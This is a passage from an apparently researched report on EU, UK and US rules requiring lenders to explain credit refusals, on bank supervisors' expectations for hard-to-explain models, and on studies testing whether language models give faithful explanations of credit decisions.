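In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025, the CJEU confirmed that Article 15(1)(h) provides "a genuine right to an explanation", covering both how the system works and the result it produced. The court reasoned that people can't effectively contest a decision if they don't understand the reasons for it. Even if the system is complex, the company must set out the "procedure and principles actually applied" and make clear what personal data went into the decision. The description must be concise and in plain language, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough.

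The judges therefore didn't adopt the expert's list. They suggested that the Vienna court could accept an explanation of how far a change in CK's data would have led to a different result. In *Explaining Explainability*, Bauer, Gill and colleagues (2025) read this as a preference for local, counterfactual explanations, which tell people what they could change. But the judges offered this kind of explanation only as one acceptable option.

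Such an explanation is easy to write for the toy scoring model. The lender used four facts from the applicant's credit report, and the model estimated a 40% risk of default, above the lender's limit of 10%. Paying off the credit cards would still have left the risk just above the limit. The lender would have approved the loan if the applicant had had no late payment and had been using 38% of their available credit.

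The words "actually applied" effectively require explanations to be faithful. This mattered in CK's case because Dun & Bradstreet had sent her a favourable score while its customer received an unfavourable assessment. The CJEU held that if the Vienna court confirmed this discrepancy, the company would have to explain how it had reached the unfavourable result.

It is less clear how an applicant could detect an unfaithful explanation. The Vienna court had asked whether the information must be detailed enough for CK to verify that the decision was based on it. The CJEU answered that people have a separate right to check their personal data, but checking the data doesn't show whether a company used the data as it claims. An applicant who suspects a false explanation may have to rely on a court or on a data protection authority, which can demand all the information it needs.

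### Trade secrets

Austrian law generally denied people access to information about their data if it would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU rejected this blanket exclusion. A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or another person's data must give the information to the competent authority or court, which decides how much the applicant may see.

A lender that rents a language model can disclose its prompts and records, but it usually doesn't have the model's weights. The SCHUFA judgment dealt with a similar problem by holding the company that had the information responsible. This may not work here, because SCHUFA sold credit scores as its own product, whereas the developer of a general-purpose model may only process prompts on the lender's behalf.

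### Consumer credit: a person must be available to explain

The revised Consumer Credit Directive, Directive (EU) 2023/2225, has applied since 20 November 2026 through national laws. Article 18(8) covers any assessment of a consumer's creditworthiness that "involves" automated processing of personal data. The decision doesn't have to be fully automated, so a bank can't avoid the duty to explain by having an officer sign every refusal. The article would also apply to a bank that uses a language model only to extract an applicant's income from payslips, if that income is part of the assessment.

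The directive, as quoted by Bauer and colleagues, requires lenders to give consumers who ask a "clear and comprehensible explanation" of the assessment. The explanation includes the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effects on the decision. The preamble adds the "main variables", which brings the European explanation closer to the US list of reasons. Consumers can also give their own view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision.

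The directive describes the explanation as part of a right to "human intervention". This suggests that a letter a model writes and sends without any employee's involvement wouldn't be enough. A lender could probably use a model to draft the letter, provided that someone who understood the assessment checked it and could answer questions. Courts have had almost no time to interpret the new rule.

### The AI Act's additional right

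The AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are meant to evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores. Annex III makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud (artificialintelligenceact.eu). Under Article 86, a person can ask for an explanation if a decision based on a high-risk system's output significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system must then explain the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken" (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*).

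The right applies even when a decision isn't fully automated, but only where EU law doesn't already provide it. A commentary published by AlgoSoc argues that its practical effect may be limited because it "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR. For ordinary consumer loans, the Consumer Credit Directive reduces its role further. It could matter more for mortgages, which that directive doesn't cover, when a loan officer decides with help from a model.

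#### Whether the right already applies

In July 2026, the EU postponed the main rules for high-risk systems through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). For credit systems, the regulation moved the rules on classification and most obligations to 2 December 2027. It didn't move Article 86, which therefore began to apply on the Act's general date of 2 August 2026.

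A lender could argue that no credit model is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply. An applicant could respond that Article 86 refers to systems listed in Annex III, and that list already exists.

The lender has a stronger argument in Article 111, which the same law amended. If a high-risk system is put into service before the postponed rules start to apply, the Act binds the company that operates it only when the system's design changes significantly after that date. Read literally, this exempts existing credit models from Article 86 for now, even though that article has taken effect. Lenders must still comply with the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive, because neither depends on whether a system is classified as high-risk.

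#### Which language models are high-risk

In May 2026, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpreted the high-risk categories. Kowalski's *AI Act* (2026) explains that human involvement doesn't change a system's classification. Several linked systems count as one if their joint outputs influence an individual decision. A language model that summarises files for a scoring model could therefore be part of a high-risk system. There is a stronger case for excluding an explaining model that runs only after the refusal, since nothing it writes affects the outcome.

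The draft also limits the category to access to essential services. According to Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026), the draft counts bank accounts and mortgages as essential but not premium credit cards, so it is unclear whether ordinary personal loans qualify.

The law firm William Fry reports that a system with a broad purpose is high-risk as a whole if that purpose includes a high-risk use. Paul, Weiss, another law firm, advises developers of general-purpose systems to exclude high-risk uses consistently in their technical documents, marketing and contracts if they want to avoid the stricter rules. This gives developers a reason to forbid customers from using their models for credit scoring.

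### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Lenders can now make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement on most legal grounds for using personal data. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health information.

Applicants must still receive information about the decision and be able to respond to it, obtain human intervention and contest the result. They also keep the right to meaningful information about the logic involved. UK courts can take the two CJEU judgments into account but don't have to follow them, because both came after the Brexit transition period ended.

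### The European explanation and the US list

The main differences are in which decisions each law covers and what the lender must disclose:

| | Decisions covered | What the lender must explain |
|---|---|---|
| US notice rules | Refusals by a person or a machine | The principal reasons |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Solely automated decisions, including scores that play a determining role | The procedure and principles actually applied, and the result |
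| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Consumer credit assessments that involve automated processing of personal data | The assessment, the logic and risks of the processing, and its effects on the decision |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions based on the output of a high-risk system, where no other EU law gives the right | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |

A US lender can give "delinquent obligations" and "number of recent inquiries" as its reasons without describing its model or saying how either factor counted. That would probably not satisfy the GDPR, because the applicant would learn nothing about the procedure. A letter that described the scoring method and gave one combination of changes that would have led to approval could be a good explanation in Europe but fail in the United States, because it might leave out a principal reason.

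The US rules are stricter in requiring every principal reason, while the European rules require more information about how the system works. Under European law, applicants normally have to ask for an individual explanation, whereas a US lender must either give the reasons or tell the applicant how to get them.

### When the deciding model reads the file as text

Suppose a deciding model refuses the example applicant after reading a prompt that mentions reduced working hours. Under the US rules, the lender has to find out which facts were principal reasons for the refusal. If the reduced hours were one of them, the notice must include them, even though the applicant mentioned them to excuse the missed payment.

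The GDPR also raises the problem of deciding which data the model "used". The model processes all the text in the prompt, so the lender could truthfully list the whole file, but the applicant would learn almost nothing from it. A more useful answer requires evidence of which facts affected the output, such as the results of rerunning the model with one fact changed. The CJEU has indicated that this kind of information can be sufficient.

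The lender can easily describe the procedure, including which model received the file, what instructions it was given and whether an officer reviewed the answer. The principles are harder to describe because a language model has no fixed list of weights and cut-off like the one the toy scoring model applies to everyone. If the lender instructs the model to give most weight to repayment history, it can report that instruction but can't assume that the model followed it. It would need tests on many files to show that the principle was "actually applied". An EU lender may therefore need evidence about the model's general behaviour as well as about one refusal, whereas a US notice requires only the reasons for the refusal.

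Randomness is also part of the procedure. In the earlier example, the model gave "approve" a probability of 0.14. If the software picks words at random according to their probabilities, about one run in seven would approve the same file. To explain the procedure honestly, a lender would have to disclose this. A lender can avoid the randomness by always choosing the more probable answer.

Free text may also contain data that the lender isn't allowed to use. An applicant might write, "I missed a payment while I was in hospital." A language model would process that sentence, whereas a scoring model with four columns has no field for it. The lender can't base a fully automated decision on health data without a valid exception, such as the applicant's explicit consent. Instructing the model to ignore the hospital stay wouldn't show that the stay had no effect on the decision, so it is safer to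 remove the sentence from the model's input.

### Doubts about technical explanations

Several researchers doubt that technical methods can fulfil these rights. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), an essay on European law, describes three such papers from 2026. The legal scholar Łukasz Górski calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction". Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber find in a systematic review that most of the literature meant to connect law with explainable AI fails to do so. In the third paper, three researchers in Germany argue on mathematical grounds that the most popular explanation methods can't show whether a decision was wrong.

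The mathematical objection is correct about attributions, which describe how a model treated a file, not whether the treatment was justified. But an explanation can help someone contest a decision even if it doesn't prove an error. For example, a letter that accurately reports the model's reasons can lead an applicant to find credit inquiries on their file that belong to someone else. The objection is more serious when the data are accurate and the applicant disputes how much weight the model gave them. An applicant can't judge that from one file, and neither the CJEU nor the Consumer Credit Directive gives them access to other people's results for comparison.

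Bauer and colleagues also see a gap between what explanation methods measure and what consumers and regulators expect to learn. They propose that a trusted intermediary between consumers and scoring companies produce reports explaining the scores. It could compare many decisions and inspect confidential information without giving either to applicants. For a rented language model, an intermediary could run altered files through the model even without the weights, but it would need access to the same model version and instructions used for the original decision.

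## What bank supervisors expect of models that are hard to explain

A bank also has to satisfy its supervisor, the public authority that checks whether it manages its risks and obeys the law. While the rules on refusal letters protect the applicant, supervisors mainly want to know whether the bank understands its models well enough to control them, because a bad model can cause thousands of losses or legal violations before anyone notices.

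### Meeting one duty and failing the other

Suppose a bank makes 1,000 loans with an average predicted default risk of 6%, and 130 borrowers default instead of the expected 60. The model badly underestimates risk, and the bank shouldn't be using it. The bank's refusal letters can still be accurate and lawful, because they only have to report which factors in the model counted against each applicant.

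The opposite failure is more likely with a deciding model. A bank can't write an accurate notice for the example applicant if nobody can establish whether the short credit history or the sentence about reduced hours led to "deny". This is true even if the bank has controls that most risk managers would call good. For example, it might have tested the model on several thousand past loans and found that the borrowers the model would have approved rarely defaulted, while also having an officer review every refusal and keeping an older scoring model ready as a replacement.

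Model validation and the duty to give reasons also differ in how much error they allow. A validator may be satisfied with a procedure that finds the right reasons for 97% of refused applicants. But the duty to give reasons applies to each applicant, and if the bank refuses 1,000 people a month, 30 of them will get the wrong reasons.

### SR 11-7 and its replacement

For 15 years the main US text on controlling models was SR 11-7, guidance that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued in April 2011. Its central idea was "effective challenge", meaning critical review by people who are competent to find a model's flaws and have enough independence and influence to get them fixed. Validation had three parts:

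- Validators assessed whether the model's design and assumptions made sense.
- They monitored whether the model still worked as intended when conditions changed.
- They compared its predictions with what happened.

A bank can do much of the second and third without knowing how a model reaches its outputs. The first is much harder to do for a language model, because nobody chose its billions of weights for a reason that a validator could examine.

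Comparing predictions with outcomes also misses some errors in lending, because the bank learns whether approved borrowers repay but seldom learns whether the people it refused would have. A model that rejects creditworthy applicants can therefore perform very well in this test.

The two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the guidance on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve issued the new version as SR 26-2, and the OCC issued it as Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026). The OCC's bulletin also withdrew a 1997 guide to examining credit scoring models. According to the law firm Orrick's comparison of the texts, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), effective challenge and validation generally carry over, but banks get more freedom in how they apply them. The agencies expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with more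 than $30 billion in assets, whereas the old guidance was aimed at banks with at least $1 billion.

The new text defines a model as a complex quantitative method that turns input data into "quantitative estimates". A tree-based scoring model fits this definition, but a language model that writes "deny" or drafts a letter fits it poorly. The agencies explicitly excluded generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) on the grounds that both are new and changing quickly.

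The guidance can therefore cover only part of a lending process. If a language model reads an applicant's payslips and passes an income figure to a scoring model, the guidance covers the scoring model but not the language model. Even for covered models, the OCC set no enforceable standards and promised that banks would not face supervisory criticism for failing to follow the guidance.

The American Banker opinion article *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* supported removing rules written for conventional statistical models but objected to removing them without a replacement. It also warned banks against relying on the label "guidance". The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had concluded that SR 11-7 was a rule under the law that lets Congress review agency rules. The article predicted that examiners would keep asking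 questions about language models whatever the new text left out.

Events soon supported that prediction. In May, the OCC's regular report on risks to banks listed a lack of explainability among the challenges of governing AI, according to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026). By June, the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking banks hard questions about AI, according to Sexton's *Bank regulators ramp up AI scrutiny in lending and underwriting* (2026), which cites a Reuters story. Campbell's *Bowman* (2026) reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, wanted less scrutiny where the risk is low. A model that refuses loans would be unlikely to qualify.

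### The examiners' framework for "super intelligence"

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with Bulletin 2026-54. The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) presents a framework to help the agency's examiners evaluate how banks use AI. The framework takes the term "super intelligence", or SI, from a recent executive order and uses it for the technologies that US law already called artificial intelligence, together with their "promise" and "potential". This definition can include a scoring model built from decision trees, whereas AI researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean a system far more capable than any human.

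The framework, in which the OCC (2026) names credit decisions among the uses it covers, is aimed mainly at generative and agentic systems. Together with the April guidance, it divides a lender's systems as follows:

| System | April 2026 guidance | November 2026 framework | Must the bank give accurate reasons for a refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-based scoring model | Covers it | Less relevant | Yes |
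| Deciding model | Excludes it | Covers it | Yes |
| Explaining model | Excludes it | Covers it | Yes, and its letter may contain them |

Explainability is a small part of the OCC's framework. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists it as one of nine factors a bank could consider when rating the risk of a particular use, alongside others such as the consequences of the decision, whether the bank can reverse it, and how much the system does on its own. The framework sets no minimum level of explainability and includes no test of whether an explanation is faithful.

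The part on compliance is more relevant to applicants. It confirms that using AI doesn't change a bank's legal obligations, so the duty to give reasons still applies. It also warns that a complex, opaque system may make it harder to explain an outcome or notice a breach of the law. It doesn't give banks a method for fulfilling their duty to give reasons.

Examiners are to judge a system by what could go wrong rather than how advanced it is. For example, the OCC says a simple rule-based program that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. This is sensible, but it could lead an examiner to underrate the risk of a model that drafts loan memos. The memo is an internal draft, yet it effectively decides the case if officers approve whatever it recommends. The framework provides a way to catch this because the degree of human oversight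 also affects the rating. Morrison Foerster reports that the framework distinguishes a person who must approve an output before the bank uses it from one who monitors the system and can step in. An examiner would still have to find out how often the approving officer disagrees with the model.

A model that explains lending decisions needs similar care, even though it can't change them, because its letters go to applicants. If it invents a reason, the applicant gets a false account of the refusal, and the same fault could affect every letter the model writes.

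None of this binds the banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC says it is setting no new expectations and doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against the document. The agency described its role differently in May 2022, when Greenfield (2022), an OCC official, set out its "supervisory expectations for banks' use of AI" in testimony to Congress.

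The practical difference may be smaller than the wording suggests. The OCC's *Statement Clarifying the Role of Supervisory Guidance* already distinguished guidance from laws and regulations, which alone have the force of law. An examiner who finds inaccurate refusal notices can still rely on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. But the examiner lacks a standard for criticising a bank before its notices become inaccurate, for instance for never testing whether its explanations match its model.

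### The reaction from Better Markets

Better Markets, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, had already made accountability for automated decisions a theme of its work. In an August submission to Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee, it treated AI mainly as an economic issue, asking who gains and who loses when software makes decisions such as whether to grant a loan, and who has to answer for the result (Better Markets, 2026).

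On 23 November a watchdog group objected that the OCC's new AI framework for banks ignores the risk of AI rejecting creditworthy people without a clear reason and leaves banks to work out how AI affects fair lending (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants*, 2026). Evan LeFlore, the group's director of AI, asked how a bank that can't explain a refusal can call its processes credible.

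The objection is partly right. The framework acknowledges that outcomes may be hard to explain, but it requires nothing of a bank that can't explain them. Comparing predictions with outcomes also tends to miss the risk of rejecting creditworthy people. However, LeFlore's question treats the duty to manage credit risk and the duty to inform applicants as one. A bank with good evidence that its process predicts defaults well could have a credible way of managing credit risk and still be unable to give an applicant an adequate explanation for a refusal.

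Phillip Basil, who directs the group's work on financial stability, also criticized the framework for omitting the principle that a bank's board and senior managers are ultimately responsible for its risks. The framework does discuss boards, according to Morrison Foerster's summary, but only lists things they "may" do, such as naming the executives accountable for AI. Basil also found the framework inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk. It directs examiners not to treat AI as one and doesn't require banks to set a separate limit on the AI risk they will accept, yet it suggests that boards may set one. These statements are compatible, but a bank could reasonably wonder which approach its examiner prefers.

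A week earlier, according to NJTODAY.NEWS, Better Markets had called for a guaranteed explanation of every adverse credit decision made with AI, and for independent audits of lending models. US law already entitles refused applicants to specific reasons, so guaranteeing an explanation would add little unless the explanation had to include more. Audits would add more, because an applicant can't tell from a single refusal letter whether the reasons in it are true.

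### Barr's warning about rent and employment records

PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reported on 18 November that Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, had warned that rent and employment records used in lending decisions can act as proxies for unfair lending. A proxy is a factor that stands in for something else, such as an applicant's ethnic origin.

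Suppose a model gives great weight to the length of an applicant's rental history, and recent immigrants in the area mostly have short ones. A notice citing "length of rental history" would be accurate, but the applicant couldn't tell from it that the model was treating people of one national origin worse than others. Discovering that requires comparing results across many applicants, so the job falls to the bank's validators and its supervisor.

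Supervisors' options for responding have been less clear since July 2026, when the federal credit rules stopped treating unequal effects as unlawful in themselves. A supervisor may now need evidence that the lender used rental history because of its link to national origin.

PYMNTS also points out that a refused applicant's rights depend on how the lender got the rental record. The lender must name any company that supplied the record in a consumer report, just as it must name a credit bureau.

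### Accepting less explanation in return for other safeguards

The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, published a paper in September 2025 arguing that it would be a mistake to demand a full explanation of every model. The paper, *Managing explanations* by Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, reviews existing rules on model risk and finds that many imply a need for explainability without mentioning it, for example by requiring banks to document and validate their models. Banks would struggle to meet such requirements with a complex AI model. Explanation methods offer only limited help because they can be inaccurate, unstable or misleading.

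The paper concludes that supervisors may need to accept a trade-off, allowing a bank to use a model that is hard to explain if it performs better than the alternatives and the bank has adequate safeguards. For models that calculate how much capital a bank must hold against losses, supervisors could limit the kinds of loans covered or set an output floor. With a floor of 72.5%, a bank whose standard calculation gives $100 million would have to hold at least $72.5 million, even if its model produced a lower figure.

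The floor works because it limits the damage from an error even when nobody understands the error. Pedro Machado of the ECB takes a conflicting view, that a bank doesn't truly control a model it can't explain. His view is more convincing when a model meets unfamiliar conditions, because good past performance is then a poor guide to how it will behave. Relying on safeguards is easier to justify when errors can be readily measured and capped.

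The extra capital required under the output floor protects a bank's depositors if the model is wrong, but it can't substitute for telling an applicant which fact in the file led to the refusal. A supervisor could therefore reasonably accept a model that makes lending decisions under this approach even though the bank could not lawfully use it to refuse consumers. Michael Hsu, a former acting head of the OCC, wants banks and regulators to judge explainability by the decision at hand, according to Central Banking's *Ex-OCC chief urges new approach to AI explainability*.

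### Singapore, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom

Supervisors elsewhere have been more willing to cover generative AI in their guidance. In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions, including risk from generative AI and AI agents. Institutions would list their uses of AI and rate each one by its impact, its complexity and how much they rely on it. The rating would determine how strictly they apply controls, including those on explainability and human oversight.

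In 2019, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority asked banks to design AI applications with an appropriate level of explainability. Its August 2024 circular on customer-facing generative AI asked banks to keep a person in control of decisions during the early stage of use, and to let customers opt out or request human intervention where practicable. This protects an applicant who wants someone to reconsider a refusal, but that person may not understand the model any better than the applicant does.

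In the United Kingdom, the Prudential Regulation Authority's principles for model risk took effect in May 2024 for banks that use their own models to calculate capital. The principles define a model more broadly than the US guidance does and include models with qualitative output, so a language model that answers "deny" could qualify. Banks may count poor explainability towards a model's complexity, which can place the model in a higher risk tier and subject it to more rigorous validation, but the principles do not automatically ban models that are hard to explain.

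## Tests of language model explanations on credit data

Researchers have tested language models in both lending roles, and the standard for a faithful explanation differs between them. When a language model explains a scoring model's output, its text has to match the actual reasons for that output. In practice, researchers check the text against a list of factors that a separate procedure computed from the scoring model. Errors can occur when the procedure computes the list or when the language model describes it.

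The explanation a model gives for a credit decision has to match the model's own behaviour. To check this, researchers have to work out which facts affect the decision by changing facts in the applicant's file and running the model again.

### Copying a list of factors, or guessing it

The simplest test of an explaining model is whether it can relay a list unchanged. In *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk*, Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two scoring models, a logistic regression and a tree-based model built with XGBoost, on 39,239 loans that the online lender LendingClub made between 2007 and 2011. Both models took 24 factors as inputs, such as income, loan purpose and recent inquiries. For 500 borrowers, the researchers ranked the factors by how much each contributed to the prediction, using the weights of the regression and Shapley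 values for XGBoost.

They instructed GPT-4 Turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to copy the ranked names in the same order. Only one of the 3,000 outputs contained a mistake. Claude changed "Number of Delinquencies in Past 2 Years" to "Past 2 Months", a small change that could still lead a borrower to look for an error that isn't there.

This result is narrower than it sounds because the models returned a list of factor names, not a letter, so they couldn't misstate a figure, reverse a direction or invent a cause. The prompt also included an instruction not to reorder the factors based on their own knowledge of credit risk. Geng and colleagues suggest a harder test, in which the model receives the borrower's data with a shuffled ranking, but they didn't run it.

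In their second experiment, the models saw the borrower's data and the predicted probability of default but no ranking, and had to name the four most important factors. Some prompts also included two other borrowers with the correct answers. The average share of the four factors that each model got right was:

| | Regression, no examples | Regression, two examples | XGBoost, no examples | XGBoost, two examples |
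|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 20% | 52% | 21% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6% | 42% | 23% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7% | 18% | 10% | 20% |

Picking four of the 24 factors at random would get 17% right on average, so three of the six results without examples are worse than chance. None of the nearly 3,000 answers without examples included all four factors, and only 21 of the 3,000 answers with examples did.

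Geng and colleagues think the language models named factors that usually matter in lending, regardless of what the scoring model had used. Examples helped more with the regression, probably because it applies the same weights to everyone, whereas a factor's importance in XGBoost can depend on the borrower's other details. Some of the mismatch may come from the data. LendingClub recorded each borrower's FICO score, the most common US credit score, in two nearly identical columns. These took the first two places in one of the published rankings, though few people would list the same score twice when explaining a decision.

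Even so, if a lender asks a language model why its scoring model refused someone but doesn't supply the factors, the answer will mostly be a guess. US law requires the reasons a lender gives to be factors it actually scored.

### Turning the list into prose

A model that writes prose can make more kinds of errors. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, built a scoring system from five models and trained it on a public dataset of 32,581 loans with 11 factors. They averaged Shapley values with LIME scores, then gave the top four factors, the direction of each one's effect and the borrower's profile to phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model that Microsoft released in 2023.

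They then applied three checks to the text. Every factor it names must be one of the four supplied, the stated directions must match the attributions, and the text must mention the most important factor.

They describe one case in detail. A 34-year-old tenant with an income of $92,000 wanted to borrow $92,000 for a business venture, and the scoring system put the risk of default at 94%:

| Factor | Effect on the predicted risk | Effect according to phi-2 |
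|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | Raised it by far the most | Not mentioned |
| Renting a home | Raised it | Raised it |
| Venture as the loan's purpose | Lowered it | Raised it |
| Income | Lowered it | Raised it |
| Age | Lowered it slightly | Raised it |

The text failed all three checks. It reversed the direction of three of the four factors it named, one of which (age) was not on the list it received. It also left out the loan amount, although borrowing a full year's income is the obvious reason for such a high risk.

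This is one case from a small, old model, and Pratama and Tseng don't present it as a failure rate. The prompt probably made things worse, because it asked phi-2 to compare the borrower with typical cases but gave little information about those cases. The case does show that a model told to rely on the supplied factors may not do so.

Pratama and Tseng blame the reversals partly on phi-2's general beliefs about credit, such as that lending to new ventures is risky, and partly on unstable attributions, because income raised the predicted risk for about half of the 100 applicants they examined and lowered it for the rest. The second explanation is less convincing, because a sensible scoring model should raise the predicted risk for low incomes and lower it for high ones, which could easily produce an even split. The prompt also gave the directions of the effects for this applicant, and phi-2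 still got some of them wrong.

The list itself had a more serious weakness, because Shapley values and LIME ranked the factors differently. They agreed on eight of the ten most important factors overall, but LIME's top factor was only eleventh by Shapley value. Averaging the two rankings can produce an order that neither method supports, and a text that copied that order perfectly would still pass every check.

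Pratama and Tseng recommend checking each text automatically and sending a fixed template whenever one fails. This is sensible, but the program doing the checking first has to identify what the text claims.

### Checking values, signs and ranks

In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) used a second language model for that step. They asked how often explanations are wrong and whether the errors affect some social groups more than others.

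One of their four datasets, German Credit, contains loan applications from 1970s Germany. They trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, on this data without the applicants' sex, age or foreign-worker status. For each of 100 applicants the forest rejected, five language models each wrote an explanation of up to 250 words, using the applicant's profile, comparison figures for accepted applicants and the three factors with the largest Shapley values. A version of xAI's Grok extracted the claims from these explanations without access to the correct answers. The researchers checked 100 of its extractions by hand and found 94 entirely correct.

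They scored the claims in three ways, all with the same formula:

accuracy = (correct claims) / (claims the explanation makes)

- Value accuracy counts whether the stated figures match the applicant's file.
- Sign accuracy counts whether each factor raised or lowered the risk as stated.
- Rank accuracy counts whether the factors presented as first, second and third really held those places.

In the running example, the three factors that most affected the applicant's score from the toy model, relative to a typical successful borrower, were the short credit history, the credit in use and the late payment, in that order. A letter to the applicant might read, "The main problem was that you are using 87% of your available credit. Your credit history of 24 months was also short, and you had one late payment." Two of the three values are correct, but the history is 14 months, not 24. All three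 signs are correct. Only the late payment is ranked correctly, so rank accuracy is one third.

If the letter gave no figure for the history, its value accuracy would rise to 100%, because the formula covers only claims in the letter. Van den Bulck and colleagues therefore measured omissions separately.

The results for German Credit were:

| | Value accuracy | Sign accuracy | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
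| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 92.7% | 93.0% |
| Mistral Large | 90.0% | 81.0% | 72.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 96.1% | 60.5% | 74.0% |
| Ministral 14B | 91.7% | 67.8% | 70.3% |

Most models copied figures well but had more trouble stating whether a factor raised or lowered the predicted risk. Three entries in the German data sound bad but lowered it: having no checking account, having no known savings and having a "critical" credit history. GPT-4o mini never described these effects correctly. Across all four datasets, 86% of the errors about direction presented something in the person's favour as a reason for the decision against them. In a refusal letter, that would be a false reason, and the applicant might waste months trying to fix something that had helped.

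#### Differences between groups

GPT-4o mini correctly identified the most important factor for 90% of the men but only 65% of the women. It tended to put the checking account first regardless of the list. The checking account was the top factor for 57% of the men and 38% of the women, so this tendency produced more errors about women. Hiding the applicant's sex from the language model wouldn't solve this, because the errors come from other facts in the file. The model still ranked factors less accurately for applicants aged 30 or over (64%) than for younger ones (86%) when sex, age and foreign-worker status were hidden.

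Other differences did come from the personal details. When the researchers relabelled older applicants as 25, GPT-4o mini's explanations became slightly more negative in tone. In a separate dataset on law school admissions, 38% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's explanations for non-white applicants stated that race and gender had played no role, compared with 12% for white applicants. With a limit of 250 words, explanations that included this statement covered fewer of the applicant's other circumstances.

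Van den Bulck and colleagues found no significant group differences in faithfulness for Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1, the two most expensive models. When they also hid the personal details, the differences in content and tone between groups disappeared for these two models as well. The German sample had only 40 women and 60 men, so they could easily have missed smaller differences. Lenders that want to keep applicants' data private by running a small model on their own computers still face a dilemma, because the smaller models made most of the mistakes.

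### What a perfect score leaves unproved

One explanation by Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 100% on all three measures. It gave a German Credit applicant the 48-month loan term as the main reason for the refusal and the low checking account balance as the second, and it correctly described the credit history as a point in the applicant's favour. It also included the claim that a low balance suggests a "limited financial cushion", and the advice that the best step would be to ask for a loan closer to 18 months.

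Neither addition came from the list. A Shapley value shows that the balance raised the predicted risk, but not why the scoring model links low balances to higher risk. Nobody tested whether the scoring model would approve an 18-month loan. The explanation may be right on both points, but its perfect score isn't evidence that it is.

The score also doesn't show that the list describes the scoring model correctly. In the running example, changing the reference borrower changed the main reason for the refusal. An explaining model could write a letter from each list, and each letter would score 100% against its own list even though their main reasons differ. The lender therefore has to test the list separately, for example by changing the values behind a listed reason and scoring the file again.

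Even a correct list can be uninformative. In Pratama and Tseng's system, a previous default ranked sixteenth of 17 inputs, although it probably affected many predictions. They explain that the loan grade, an internal rating from A to G, already reflected earlier defaults, so the separate column added little to the scoring system's predictions. A letter that cited "loan grade" would match the list, but the applicant would learn only that the lender had rated them badly. That is close to the statements about internal standards that US rules reject.

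### A deciding model's stated reasons and its behaviour

AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test so far of a language model that makes the lending decision itself, in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*. They gave versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen with 7 to 9 billion weights 21 facts about each LendingClub borrower and asked for the probability that the borrower would repay. Across pairs of one borrower who repaid and one who didn't, the models gave the higher probability to the one who repaid 61% to 67% of the time. The figure was 73% for LightGBM, a tree-based model trained on the same kind of loans.

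The researchers computed Shapley values for 250 loans, which took about 440 runs per loan, or 110,000 per model. They also asked the models whether each factor has a positive effect on repayment, a negative effect or none.

The published evidence gives limited support to their conclusion that the models' self-explanations "often fail to align" with the Shapley values. It covers three models and two factors, the debt-to-income ratio and LendingClub's sub-grade (a rating from A1 to G5). In these six comparisons, the models' explanations generally matched their behaviour. The one clear exception was a partial mismatch. Gemma's explanation was that a higher debt ratio makes repayment less likely, but high ratios sometimes raised its estimate of a borrower's chance of repaying.

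The prompt also named a factor without describing a borrower, so the models' answers were about lending in general, while an applicant would ask about a particular decision. A model could correctly state that debt usually makes repayment less likely and still cite debt for a refusal that had nothing to do with it. The models wrote a short explanation for each loan, but the paper doesn't compare those explanations with the Shapley values.

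The Shapley values are an imperfect standard too. A loan with sub-grade B3 always has grade B, but the calculation changes one without the other, which gives the model impossible files. This may explain why all three language models appeared to rely more on the grade, while LightGBM relied more on the sub-grade. The two columns contain much the same information, so varying them separately reveals little about which one mattered.

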